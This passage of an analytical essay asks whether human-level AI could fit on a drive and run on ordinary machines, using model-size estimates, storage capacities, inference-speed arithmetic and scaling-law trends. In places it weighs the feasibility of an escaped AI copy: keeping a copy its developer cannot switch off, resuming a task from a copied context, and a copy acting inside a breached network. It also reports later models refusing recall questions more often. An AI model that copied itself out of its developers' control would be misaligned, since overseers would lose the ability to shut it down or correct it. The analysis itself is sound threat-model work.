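| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking (Anthropic) | 1.6 trillion | 0.50 to 5.1 trillion | 0.85 TB | 10 TB |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion | 0.13 TB | 1.5 TB |

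The bands at the top of the table are probably too narrow. Li warns that only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, so the largest estimates extrapolate it past most of the data. The estimates stop in mid-2026, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Estimates for newer models need no correction for age, though, because Li finds that the number of parameters needed to store a fact has not fallen over time.

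### The case of Claude Opus

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 in the last row of the table is too unreliable to treat as a measurement. With extended reasoning off, the estimates for four successive versions of Opus are about 892 billion parameters (4.5), 1.3 trillion (4.6), 538 billion (4.7) and 236 billion (4.8). If these were right, Anthropic would have cut the model to less than a fifth of its size between 4.6 and 4.8 while improving it.

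Li attributes the later versions' lower scores to their refusing to answer far more often. A refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that has become more cautious looks like one that knows less. The method is very sensitive to this because the line rises only 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in the estimate. Opus fell from 73.5 percent to 61.9 percent between versions 4.6 and 4.8, and that loss of 11.6 points divides the estimate by 10^(11.6/15.9), or about 5.4. Even a loss of 8 points would divide it by about 3.2, enough to move it from the middle of the band to the bottom. When Li subtracts points for wrong answers, so that a refusal scores better than a wrong answer, the versions largely return to the expected order. Li treats the estimates for models like these as lower bounds.

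Reasoning affects the score as well as caution. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points when Li let it reason at length before answering, which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in estimated size for the same weights. Reasoning can't put new facts into a model, so presumably it helps the model find facts it already has. The recall method therefore measures how much a model can and will retrieve under particular conditions. A high score is fairly good evidence that a model is large, but a model with a low score may be large too.

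The recall estimates for Opus differ by more than a factor of five, its price and speed are mainly evidence of how many active parameters it has, and Musk was speaking about a competitor's product. Opus could therefore have anywhere from several hundred billion to several trillion parameters.

### Comparison with drives on sale

This answer is precise enough to assess Premise 2. Seagate put 30-terabyte hard drives on general sale in July 2025, and Solidigm has offered a 122.88-terabyte solid-state drive for data centres since the same year. Any larger drives released since then make the premise even harder to defend.

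Every open-weight model in the first table would fit on the Seagate drive several times over, even at 16 bits. So would a typical closed model at Li's central estimate. The most extreme case in Li's results is GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gives more time to work. The top of its band is 17.1 trillion parameters, or 34 TB at 16 bits. That is slightly too large for the hard drive but would fill less than a third of the solid-state drive. In K3's format, a model of that size would take up 9 TB.

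If GPT-6 had the rumoured 10 trillion parameters, it would take up 20 TB at 16 bits per parameter or 5.3 TB at 4.25 bits, and either version would fit on the 30-terabyte drive. A model stored at 16 bits would need more than 61 trillion parameters, about 22 times as many as K3, to exceed the capacity of the Solidigm drive. That drive could also hold the 100 TB that Moravec gives for the brain's storage, the largest of the anatomical estimates.

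### How near these systems are to human level

A defender of premise 2 can reply that none of this matters if the models are far below human level, because a program that matched a person might be far larger. This reply has some force, but how much depends on what the models can do.

In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months. If that holds, in about four months somebody will probably publish a model of known size that performs about as well as today's best closed model, so the uncertainty about closed models' sizes matters less. There is a dispute over how Moonshot trained K3, but its outcome wouldn't change the size of the model's file.

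The size of the lag depends on the test. The best open model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, is close to the frontier in some kinds of programming but clearly behind it in general. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets realistic tasks to complete by typing commands on a computer, Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench-Science, however, IThome's table of results gives K3.1 Pro 38.1 and Astra 68.1. Developers choose which tests to publish, so a broader index is a useful check. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines many tests into one score. K3.1 Pro scores 46.6 on it and Ergo 38, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, while Tom's Hardware reports 58 for Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro also ranks only thirteenth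 overall, though first among open models, on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that draws on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used the models for real work and counts signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands.

Size explains only part of this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fifth as many parameters as K3.1 Pro but scores 45 on the same index, less than two points lower.

How models compare with people depends heavily on the kind of task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, K3.1 Pro scores 94.2 percent. People with or working towards doctorates in the relevant subject scored about 65 percent on a larger set of GPQA questions. Models do worse when a job takes many steps and nobody has set it out as a question. K3.1 Pro scores 43.2 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 23.7 percent on Harvey Legal Agent, a test of legal work.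 The closed models with published results on these tests do no better. These scores show that models often fail at the kind of work people do for a living, but they don't measure the gap between models and people, because the test makers pick tasks that are hard for models and the results don't include scores for people.

Reliability is another weakness of V4.1 Flash. Tom's Hardware reports that it answered 43 percent of the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, among the best results for an open model, but ranked near the bottom overall because it tends to invent an answer when it doesn't know one.

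However, Moonshot describes a sustained technical project in which K3.1 Pro, a model whose file fits on a laptop drive, built a simulation of a walking human body. Over 167 rounds, the model examined its results, found out why the figure kept collapsing and revised the controller until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. When one approach failed to improve the arm movements, it ran experiments on the simulator instead of making further small adjustments. Moonshot chose this example, and it does not show how often such projects succeed.

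The open models of late 2026 probably don't meet the definition used here, competence in most fields, and they fall short by different amounts in different fields. Premise 2 can be true only if the missing ability would take up an enormous amount of space. A person-level system stored in K3's format would need nearly 80 times as many parameters as K3 to be too large for the Solidigm drive. Nothing in the comparison between V4.1 Flash and K3.1 Pro suggests that these models fall short mainly because they are too small.

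### What the file leaves out

A model's test scores often depend on things that aren't in its weights file. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions. K3.1 Pro answers 51.1 percent of them without tools and 70.0 percent with tools, according to IThome. On ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, it scores 39 percent with five attempts at each puzzle, and 63 percent when it can also write and run Python code. A model run from a copy of the weights file would get only the lower scores until someone connected it to the same tools.

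Most of these tools add little to the storage needed. K3's repository on Hugging Face includes the settings and short scripts that describe how to prepare its input, each a few tens of kilobytes at most. Free programs such as vLLM perform the calculations. Work in many steps also requires an agent program, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Developers often tune their own agent programs, but on the programming test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 percent with Moonshot's program and 67.3 percent with an open-source alternative.

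Outside data is harder to account for. A model that looks things up on the web relies on far more information than any single drive contains, but nobody would count the web as part of the model, just as nobody counts a library as part of a reader's brain. A copied model can still look things up, but only where it has an internet connection.

A closed service may use more than one model. In notes on its tests of Claude Fable 5, Moonshot reported that the service fell back to another model on 35 percent of the tasks in one programming benchmark. Reproducing the full service would then take more than one weights file.

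Finally, the weights do not change while the model works, so they contain no record of what it is doing. To continue an unfinished task, a copy would also need the text of the task so far and any files the model had written. Copying the key-value cache too would avoid having to recompute it. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cache takes up 890 bytes per token, so even the model's maximum context of a million tokens would add only 0.89 GB to a file of roughly 290 GB.

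## Why a model that fits on a drive may still not run there

According to Apple's *Mac Studio* page, the 2026 version of this desktop computer is available with up to 16 TB of storage and 512 GB of memory. The drive could hold ten copies of Kimi K3, but the memory could hold only about a third of one. Memory matters because a computer running a language model has to read a great deal of data for every word, and drives are slow to read. Digital Trends concluded that K3 is easy to download but not to run, and that running it takes a server with many specialised chips. Premise 3 is the same claim about human-level software, that ordinary machines could not run it at a useful speed.

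### How a model writes one token

K3 represents the latest token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which passes through 93 layers. At each layer, the computer has to fetch the parameters before it can multiply and add. In every layer but the first, it scores the 896 experts and fetches only the 16 with the highest scores, plus two that every token uses. After the last layer, it calculates a score for each of about 160,000 possible tokens and picks one. It can't start again at the first layer until it has picked this token, because the next one depends on it.

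Reading the parameters usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Willison gives figures for Apple's M3 Ultra chip, which performs 26 trillion operations a second but reads only 819 GB a second from memory. In the time it takes to read one 4-bit parameter, it could do about 17 operations, and the model needs two. The speed of reading therefore sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

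K3 has 104 billion active parameters at 4.25 bits each, so the computer must read 104 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 55 GB, per token. The table applies the formula to three typical reading speeds.

| Where the weights are | Reading speed | Time per token | Time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | 0.25 GB/s | 220 seconds | 2.6 days |
| Solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
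| Accelerator memory | 8,000 GB/s | 7 milliseconds | 7 seconds |

An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, with very fast memory attached. No accelerator has enough memory to hold all of K3, so operators divide the model among at least eight, which read their shares at the same time.

The table slightly understates how much data K3 must read. With everything except the routed experts at 16 bits, as in the published file, each token requires about 137 GB. Eight accelerators reading 8 TB a second each could read enough for about 470 tokens a second. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and only 118 on sixteen. At these speeds, the chips spend much of their time exchanging results and starting thousands of small calculations. Better software alone raised the speed of SGLang, a rival to vLLM, from 44.3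 to 112.5 tokens a second on eight chips.

Speculative decoding gets around the limit by producing several tokens from each reading of the weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Guessing seven tokens at a time raised vLLM's speed on sixteen chips from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on code and similar tasks but 2.6 on creative writing.

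### What caching changes

A machine with too little memory for the whole model can still keep the most heavily used parts there. About half of K3's active parameters are the same for every token, and only the routed experts change. *WARP*, the program that runs K3 on a 64 GB laptop, compresses the shared half to 27 GB and keeps it in memory. The drive then has to supply only about 17 GB per token instead of 44 GB. The laptop's internal drive reads 12.78 GB a second, so reading the experts takes about 1.3 seconds per token, and the calculations add to that. The measured speed is 0.45 to 0.62 tokens a second.

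That drive is unusually fast. With the same file on an external USB drive that ran at 0.94 GB a second, one token took about thirteen seconds, according to the project's discussion on Hugging Face. Someone could carry K3 away on a pocket drive, but would want to copy it to a faster drive before using it.

WARP also uses spare memory to keep recently used experts in case a later token needs them. This helps only modestly, because successive tokens mostly choose different experts. With 17 GB set aside, 36 percent of the experts the program needed were already in memory. Reducing the memory set aside to 3 GB slowed the program by only about a tenth. Increasing it to 23 GB raised the share to 38 percent but cut the speed to about 0.08 tokens a second, because the laptop ran short of memory and began moving data out to the drive.

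Another option is to use fewer experts per token. With 8, K3 generated 0.89 tokens a second and, on the prompts tested, produced the same text as with 16. With 4, it reached 1.06 tokens a second but stopped following the prompt within a few tokens.

### The key-value cache

The model also uses the text so far to choose the next token. For every token, an ordinary attention layer computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token with the keys of all the earlier ones to measure how relevant each is, then averages their values, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them in the key-value cache.

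The cache grows with the text and can become larger than the model. SGLang's developers calculate that the standard design, with K3's dimensions, would store 48 kilobytes per token in each layer. Over 93 layers and a million tokens, the most that K3 can handle, that would be about 4.6 TB, three times the size of the weights file. Moonshot avoided this by having 69 of the layers keep a summary of fixed size, which they overwrite as the text grows. The other 24 keep a compressed record of every token, which takes 27 kilobytes per token across all 24, or about 27 GB for a million tokens.

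The cache also affects speed, because the computer has to read both the cache and the weights for every token. When eight chips share K3 in the simplest way, each reads an eighth of the active weights, about 17 GB, but keeps its own full copy of the cache. With a million tokens of text, each chip would spend more time reading the cache than the weights.

### Why large installations are efficient

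Each conversation needs its own cache, but all conversations use the same weights. A server can therefore read a parameter once and apply it to many users' tokens. This is called batching, and it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused. A mixture-of-experts model needs a large batch to benefit fully. Each token uses 16 of K3's 896 experts, so each expert processes one token in 56 on average. If a batch contains one token from each of a thousand users, the server can read an expert once and apply it to about 18 tokens.

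Each chip produces far more output in a large installation that serves many users at once. When eight GB300s serve one user at 112.5 tokens a second, each chip produces about 14. In a larger installation set up to maximise total output, SGLang's developers report 2,808 tokens a second per chip, about 200 times as many, although each user gets only 18.7. In its announcement of K3, Moonshot recommends using 64 or more accelerators together for efficiency, but the model can run on far fewer.

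Big data centres are therefore more economical even where a small machine would work. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output. A laptop running K3 continuously at 0.6 tokens a second would produce about 52,000 tokens a day, for which Moonshot would charge 78 cents. Few people would choose the laptop to save money, but someone who wanted a copy that Moonshot could not switch off might accept the inefficiency.

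### What people have used to run the largest models

To run K3 at full speed, vLLM requires at least eight Nvidia B300 chips or sixteen of the earlier B200s. One user ran it on sixteen older H200 chips in two servers and posted the measurements on Hugging Face. Loading the model took eleven minutes. The weights filled about 103 GB of each chip's 141 GB, and about 8 GB was left for the key-value cache, enough for some 309,000 tokens across all conversations. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimates that a system with 12 to 16 H200s would cost 100 to 200 million yen (about $670,000 to $1.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar). He thinks this is unrealistic for individuals but within reach of companies and research institutions.

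Models with a trillion parameters need much less. Geerling connected four Mac Studios by cable in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, and AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports the speeds. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports a similar speed of 25 tokens a second for Kimi K2, provided the machines use a fast method of reading each other's memory.

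The evidence for K3 on a workstation is weaker. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises a user's account of running a heavily quantized version on a machine with 768 GB of memory and two consumer graphics cards. The standard speed test crashed, so 4 tokens per second is only a rough figure.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second, one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
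| Laptop, 64 GB | Kimi K3, compressed to 982 GB | 0.45 to 0.62 | *WARP* |
| Laptop, 128 GB | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | about 1.7 | Willison |
| Workstation, 768 GB | Kimi K3, heavily quantized | about 4 | 0dev |
| One Mac Studio | DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion | 21.1 | AppleInsider |
| Two Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 21.6 | AppleInsider |
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 28.3 | AppleInsider |
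| Sixteen H200s | Kimi K3 | 16.8 | Hugging Face |
| Eight GB300s | Kimi K3 | 111 | vLLM |

Four desktop computers thus ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking faster than two servers full of accelerators ran K3. This is partly because Kimi K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters, less than a third as many as K3. The H200 also can't calculate directly with K3's 4-bit numbers, and the user who ran the test attributes the low speed to converting them. The two servers had a much higher total speed when they handled many requests at once, producing 147 tokens a second across 54 requests.

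The best candidate for a single desktop is a model with few active parameters, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its roughly 290 GB file fits in the largest Mac Studio's memory. For each token, the computer must read the model's 16 billion active parameters, which take up 8.5 GB at 4.25 bits each. The M3 Ultra reads memory at 819 GB a second, so the calculated limit is 96 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower. DeepSeek V3.1, with 37 billion active parameters, reached about half its calculated limit on one Mac Studio. A quarter of the limit for V4.1 Flash would still be 24 tokens a second, and the model scores within two points of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Premise 3 is therefore false for models at this level on an expensive desktop computer.

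### Whether a slow system is still human-level

Another possible objection to premise 3 is that speed has nothing to do with level. A person who took a week over a proof that others finish in a day would still have proved it. On this view, K3 has the same abilities on a laptop as in a data centre, apart from any loss from compression, but takes longer to use them.

People are not very fast either. Adults typically read English at about 240 words a minute, and the fast typist in Zheng and Meister's survey types 120. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so these rates are roughly 5 and 3 tokens a second. The workstation, at 4 tokens a second, writes faster than the typist. The laptop, at 0.6, writes only 27 words a minute, but running around the clock it could write 39,000 words a day, far more than almost any author.

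However, the reader would never see many of those words, because K3 always reasons in writing before it answers. It generates reasoning tokens at the same rate as the rest of its output. If it reasons for 10,000 tokens, the laptop takes more than four and a half hours to begin the answer, while eight GB300s take a minute and a half.

Running slowly may be acceptable for work that takes people weeks. Moonshot says that K3 took about two hours to reproduce astrophysics results that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. It does not say how fast K3 ran. At a hundredth of that speed, the job would have taken a little over eight days of continuous work, about as long as the researcher would need. This is a single example that the developer chose, but it suggests that a much slower model would still be fast enough for some tasks.

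A slow copy would be at a serious disadvantage in any task where it had to keep up with others. It could not hold a telephone conversation, and if it broke into a network, the defenders could respond between its steps. It would also be competing with copies of the same model that run about two hundred times as fast on proper hardware.

The laptop is also slow at reading. A model can process input tokens in batches, so it normally reads much faster than it writes. The workstation's owner reported 50 to 70 tokens a second for reading and 4 for writing. On the laptop, the drive limits both speeds. WARP splits a picture into as many as 256 positions, which pass through the model like text tokens at about 2.8 seconds each, so K3 needs up to twelve minutes to process one image. At that rate, the laptop would take ten hours to read a 10,000-word report, which a person could read in about 40 minutes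 and the workstation in about four.

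## How capability grows with size, and why smaller models catch up

Every premise about size depends on how many parameters a given ability needs. Researchers have found that text prediction improves regularly with model size. The relation between size and ability is looser, and the number of parameters needed for a given ability keeps falling. On many tests, a model that fits on one graphics card now matches the best models of about a year earlier.

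### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, training text or computation. They advised spending most of any extra computation on a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same computation, it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had learned from much less text.

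Hoffmann's group described the error with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

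The middle term shows what a limited size costs:

- 70 billion parameters: 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.0835
- 700 billion parameters: 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10^11)^0.34 = 0.0382

Ten times as many parameters therefore lower the loss by about 0.045. For a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the total loss falls from 1.94 to 1.89, so the typical probability of the correct token rises from 14.4 to 15.1 percent. The loss of 1.89 is an extrapolation, because the models used to fit the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters.

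In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a graph and found that the published constants fit the data poorly. Their own constants hardly change the size term, which becomes 0.081 and 0.037, but they cut the term for training text by more than half, from 0.163 to 0.075 at 1.4 trillion tokens.

### Why a lower loss is not the same as more ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with difficult thinking. A model can lower its loss by learning to spell rare names or imitate legal notices, while the few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct barely affect the average.

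In long tasks, however, a small improvement can matter a lot. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes about 8 percent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 60 percent.

Test scores also have a floor and a ceiling. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) fits an S-shaped curve relating models' scores to their loss on the correct answers. At high loss, models score no better than guessing. As loss falls, their scores climb steeply and then level off. A drop in loss that greatly raises scores on one test can therefore leave scores on another unchanged.

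In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, sometimes scored lower than base models trained with less computation. After post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and work through problems, the best scores rose much more consistently with computation.

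The scaling formula therefore can't show how large a human-level system must be, because it doesn't specify the size at which an ability appears, and its constants describe one kind of network trained on one collection of text.

### Why the same ability needs fewer parameters each year

Smaller models catch up partly because developers now train them on much more text. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In Hoffmann's formula, extra text can make up for having fewer parameters, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has the same loss as one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu's constants, the smaller model needs about 20 billion parameters to match. Training the smaller model takes one and a half to three times as much computation, but it then uses less computation for each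 token it produces.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement of small models mainly to larger, more carefully cleaned training datasets. Tsinghua University, where many of them work, also credits advances in network design and training algorithms.

A change of design can make the file larger. In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token scored the same as a mixture-of-experts model that uses 10 billion of its 122 billion. The mixture-of-experts model needed less computation but four and a half times the storage.

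Reinforcement learning improves a model without adding parameters. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such post-training helps most with hard mathematics and following instructions, where base models scored far below the best post-trained ones. Base models were already close on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Distillation from larger models also helps smaller models catch up.

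### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the trend with a single number, capability density:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a reference model would need to match its test scores. The estimate uses two curves. The first predicts loss from size and was fitted to small reference models, trained for this purpose, with 5 million to 800 million parameters. The second predicts test scores from loss and was fitted to larger, well-trained models. Working backwards from a model's test score through both curves gives its effective parameter count. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

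They applied this to 29 open-weight base models released from February 2023 onwards, using five benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), BBH (logical reasoning), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (both programming). Density rose from below 0.1 for the first Llama to about 3 for the best small models by late 2024. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months, though the journal version, published in 2025, gives 3.5 months.

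Density that doubles every 3.5 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 10.8, in a year. If that continued, a model matching the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 would need about 260 billion parameters after one year and 24 billion after two. The 24-billion-parameter model would take up 13 GB in K3's number format. Matching K3 would take 19 million parameters after five years and 134 parameters after ten. The last figure is implausible, so the trend must slow at some point, but the fitted line cannot be used to predict when.

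There are reasons to expect the trend to slow well before then. Much of the early gain came from correcting the mistake of training models on too little text. Training data has already grown about tenfold, from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, and there may not be enough good text for many more such increases. The trend is also based on less than two years of data.

The measurement probably exaggerates the gains from longer training. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference models have 1 trillion training tokens, however many the model under test had. A reference model can then match a model trained on more text only by being larger, and eventually no size is enough. For example, under Hoffmann's constants (Xiao and colleagues fitted their own), a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would match a reference model of about 140 billion parameters, for a density of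 14. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would outperform a reference model of any size, so its density would have no finite value.

Prices give a rough independent check on the Densing Law. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, including the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers as well as better models. If prices were proportional to size, the law alone would imply a fall by a factor of nearly 11 a year. This difference does not refute the law, because prices also depend on how many tokens a model writes, but it suggests that planning for a slower rate of shrinkage is safer. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the progress at the top came from models that cost more to run, so the best available ability may not become cheaper even though a fixed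 level of ability does.

### What the best 13-billion-parameter models can do

Zhang and colleagues give more detail because they treat each test separately. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of scores for open models with about 2,000 new ones, covering releases from 2022 to March 2026. For a given size and date, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. This score shows what developers can achieve at that size, and a few unusually high results have little effect on it.

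| Test | Best attainable score at 13 billion parameters, earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Small models have nearly solved the hardest level of a well-known mathematics test, but larger models are still clearly better on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scale still limits abilities that depend on knowledge.

The contrast is probably smaller than the table suggests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists an 8-billion-parameter model at 74 percent on MMLU-Pro and a 14-billion-parameter one at 77 percent, both from spring 2025. GPT-5 scored 87 percent that August. Zhang and colleagues probably got a lower score, 0.52, because they followed the method of a public leaderboard, which checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it reason first.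 A model of this size can therefore score higher than 0.52.

They also grouped models by training computation instead of size, and found that the best attainable scores on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, hardly changed from one period to the next. Mathematics scores did improve, but mostly among models trained with a lot of computation. So small models seem to have caught up largely because developers used far more training computation per parameter. These models are easy to store and copy, but training them still takes a large computer.

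### How long frontier ability takes to reach one graphics card

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on consumer hardware to match the best models of any size. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, has 32 GB of memory. Epoch calculated that it can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with some room for the key-value cache. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best models small enough for such a card and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average delay between them.

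| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote between two answers | 12.4 months |

These figures use data up to August 2025, but later results look similar. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the company's index, matching GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. The delay for open-weight models of any size was about four months in early 2026, so restricting the comparison to models that run on one consumer graphics card seems to add only a few months.

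In August 2026 Alibaba's next version, Qwen 3.8 27B, did better still. It scored one point below a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters, about 63 times as many (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model takes up about 15 GB, roughly a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3's file. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1,800 GB a second, so by the limit described in the previous section it could generate at most about 120 tokens a second with this model.

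*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model for the same laptop, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. In May 2024 that was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 10 on the index. Two years later Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with fewer than half as many parameters. The article describes the overall trend as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which is misleading because a test score of 46 does not mean 4.6 times the ability of a score of 10.

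### Reasoning for longer instead of storing more

A model that writes out its reasoning does more calculation before it answers. Each token takes one pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, but the model can write down an intermediate result and start the next pass from it. A 27-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens performs about 540 trillion operations, as many as a model a hundred times its size would perform in 100 tokens.

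On Artificial Analysis' index, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 37 without reasoning and 42 with it. The largest model in the family, with 397 billion parameters, scored 45 with reasoning. Turning reasoning on therefore gained the small model five points, while switching to a model nearly fifteen times as large gained another three. Reasoning took longer, because the small model wrote 98 million tokens during the tests instead of 25 million.

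Artificial Analysis later switched to harder tests, on which reasoning makes a larger relative difference. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the newer model, with the same weights throughout, a score of 10 without reasoning and scores of 16, 18 and 20 as the permitted amount of reasoning increases. The first step adds 6 points, and the next two together add only 4. The average task took 13 minutes without reasoning and 29 at the highest setting.

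On another of the company's scales, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 with reasoning and 262 without it. The lower score is about level with the 263 of K2 Horizon 7B, which has about a quarter as many parameters. The two models come from different developers, so reasoning is only one of the differences between them.

Reasoning has also accounted for much of the recent progress at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of the reasoning models may also be larger, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

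Reasoning affects premises 1 and 3 in opposite ways. It lets a smaller file reach a given level of capability, which weakens the case that human-level software must be large. But it also makes the model generate many more tokens, so a slow machine loses much of the benefit. Even with reasoning, small models do poorly on factual recall.

### Very small systems that do one thing

Some programs far smaller than any of these models perform superbly at a single task. Stockfish, a chess program that plays much better than any person, adopted a neural network of about 20 MB in 2020. The network only evaluates positions. The rest of the program searches through millions of them every second, so it also uses computation to make up for a small file.

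In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess network that does not look ahead. They trained it on positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people online, about the level of a strong grandmaster. It has 270 million parameters, many times more than Stockfish's network, but it plays worse than Stockfish.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in 2025, has 7 million parameters, or 14 MB at 16 bits each. It solves ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of intermediate numbers, and it repeatedly runs the same two-layer network over them to improve the draft. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in the first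 ARC collection and 8 percent in the harder second one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best general models of the time, solved 37 and 5 percent in the same comparison.

These results refute one version of premise 1, the idea that hard thinking in itself takes a great many parameters. They are much weaker evidence about general ability. Jolicoeur-Martineau's training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles and many altered copies of them, though not the answers. The finished model accepts only grids, so it can't read a question in English.

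Ten thousand separate skills, each stored in a tiny network of 14 MB, would take up 140 GB, which fits on most modern laptops. As an estimate of the size of a general system, this total leaves out the part of human ability that is hardest to estimate. A person at work also has to recognise which skill a situation calls for, combine several skills, and deal with problems nobody has prepared them for, and the tiny networks do none of this.

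### Whether small models are tuned to the tests

Benchmark scores may also overstate how useful small general models are. Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at and can train a model on many similar questions, which raises its scores faster than its usefulness. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models they measured may have seen test questions or been trained too heavily for the tests. Epoch AI thinks such tuning is more likely among small open models, and that the real delay before ability reaches a consumer graphics card may be somewhat longer than its figures.

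The LM Arena result fits this suspicion. Users there ask their own questions, which are harder to prepare for, and the delay is 12.4 months instead of 6 or 7. But voters also respond to style, so the longer delay could have other causes. Delays vary by subject too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models of any size trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, compared with four months overall.

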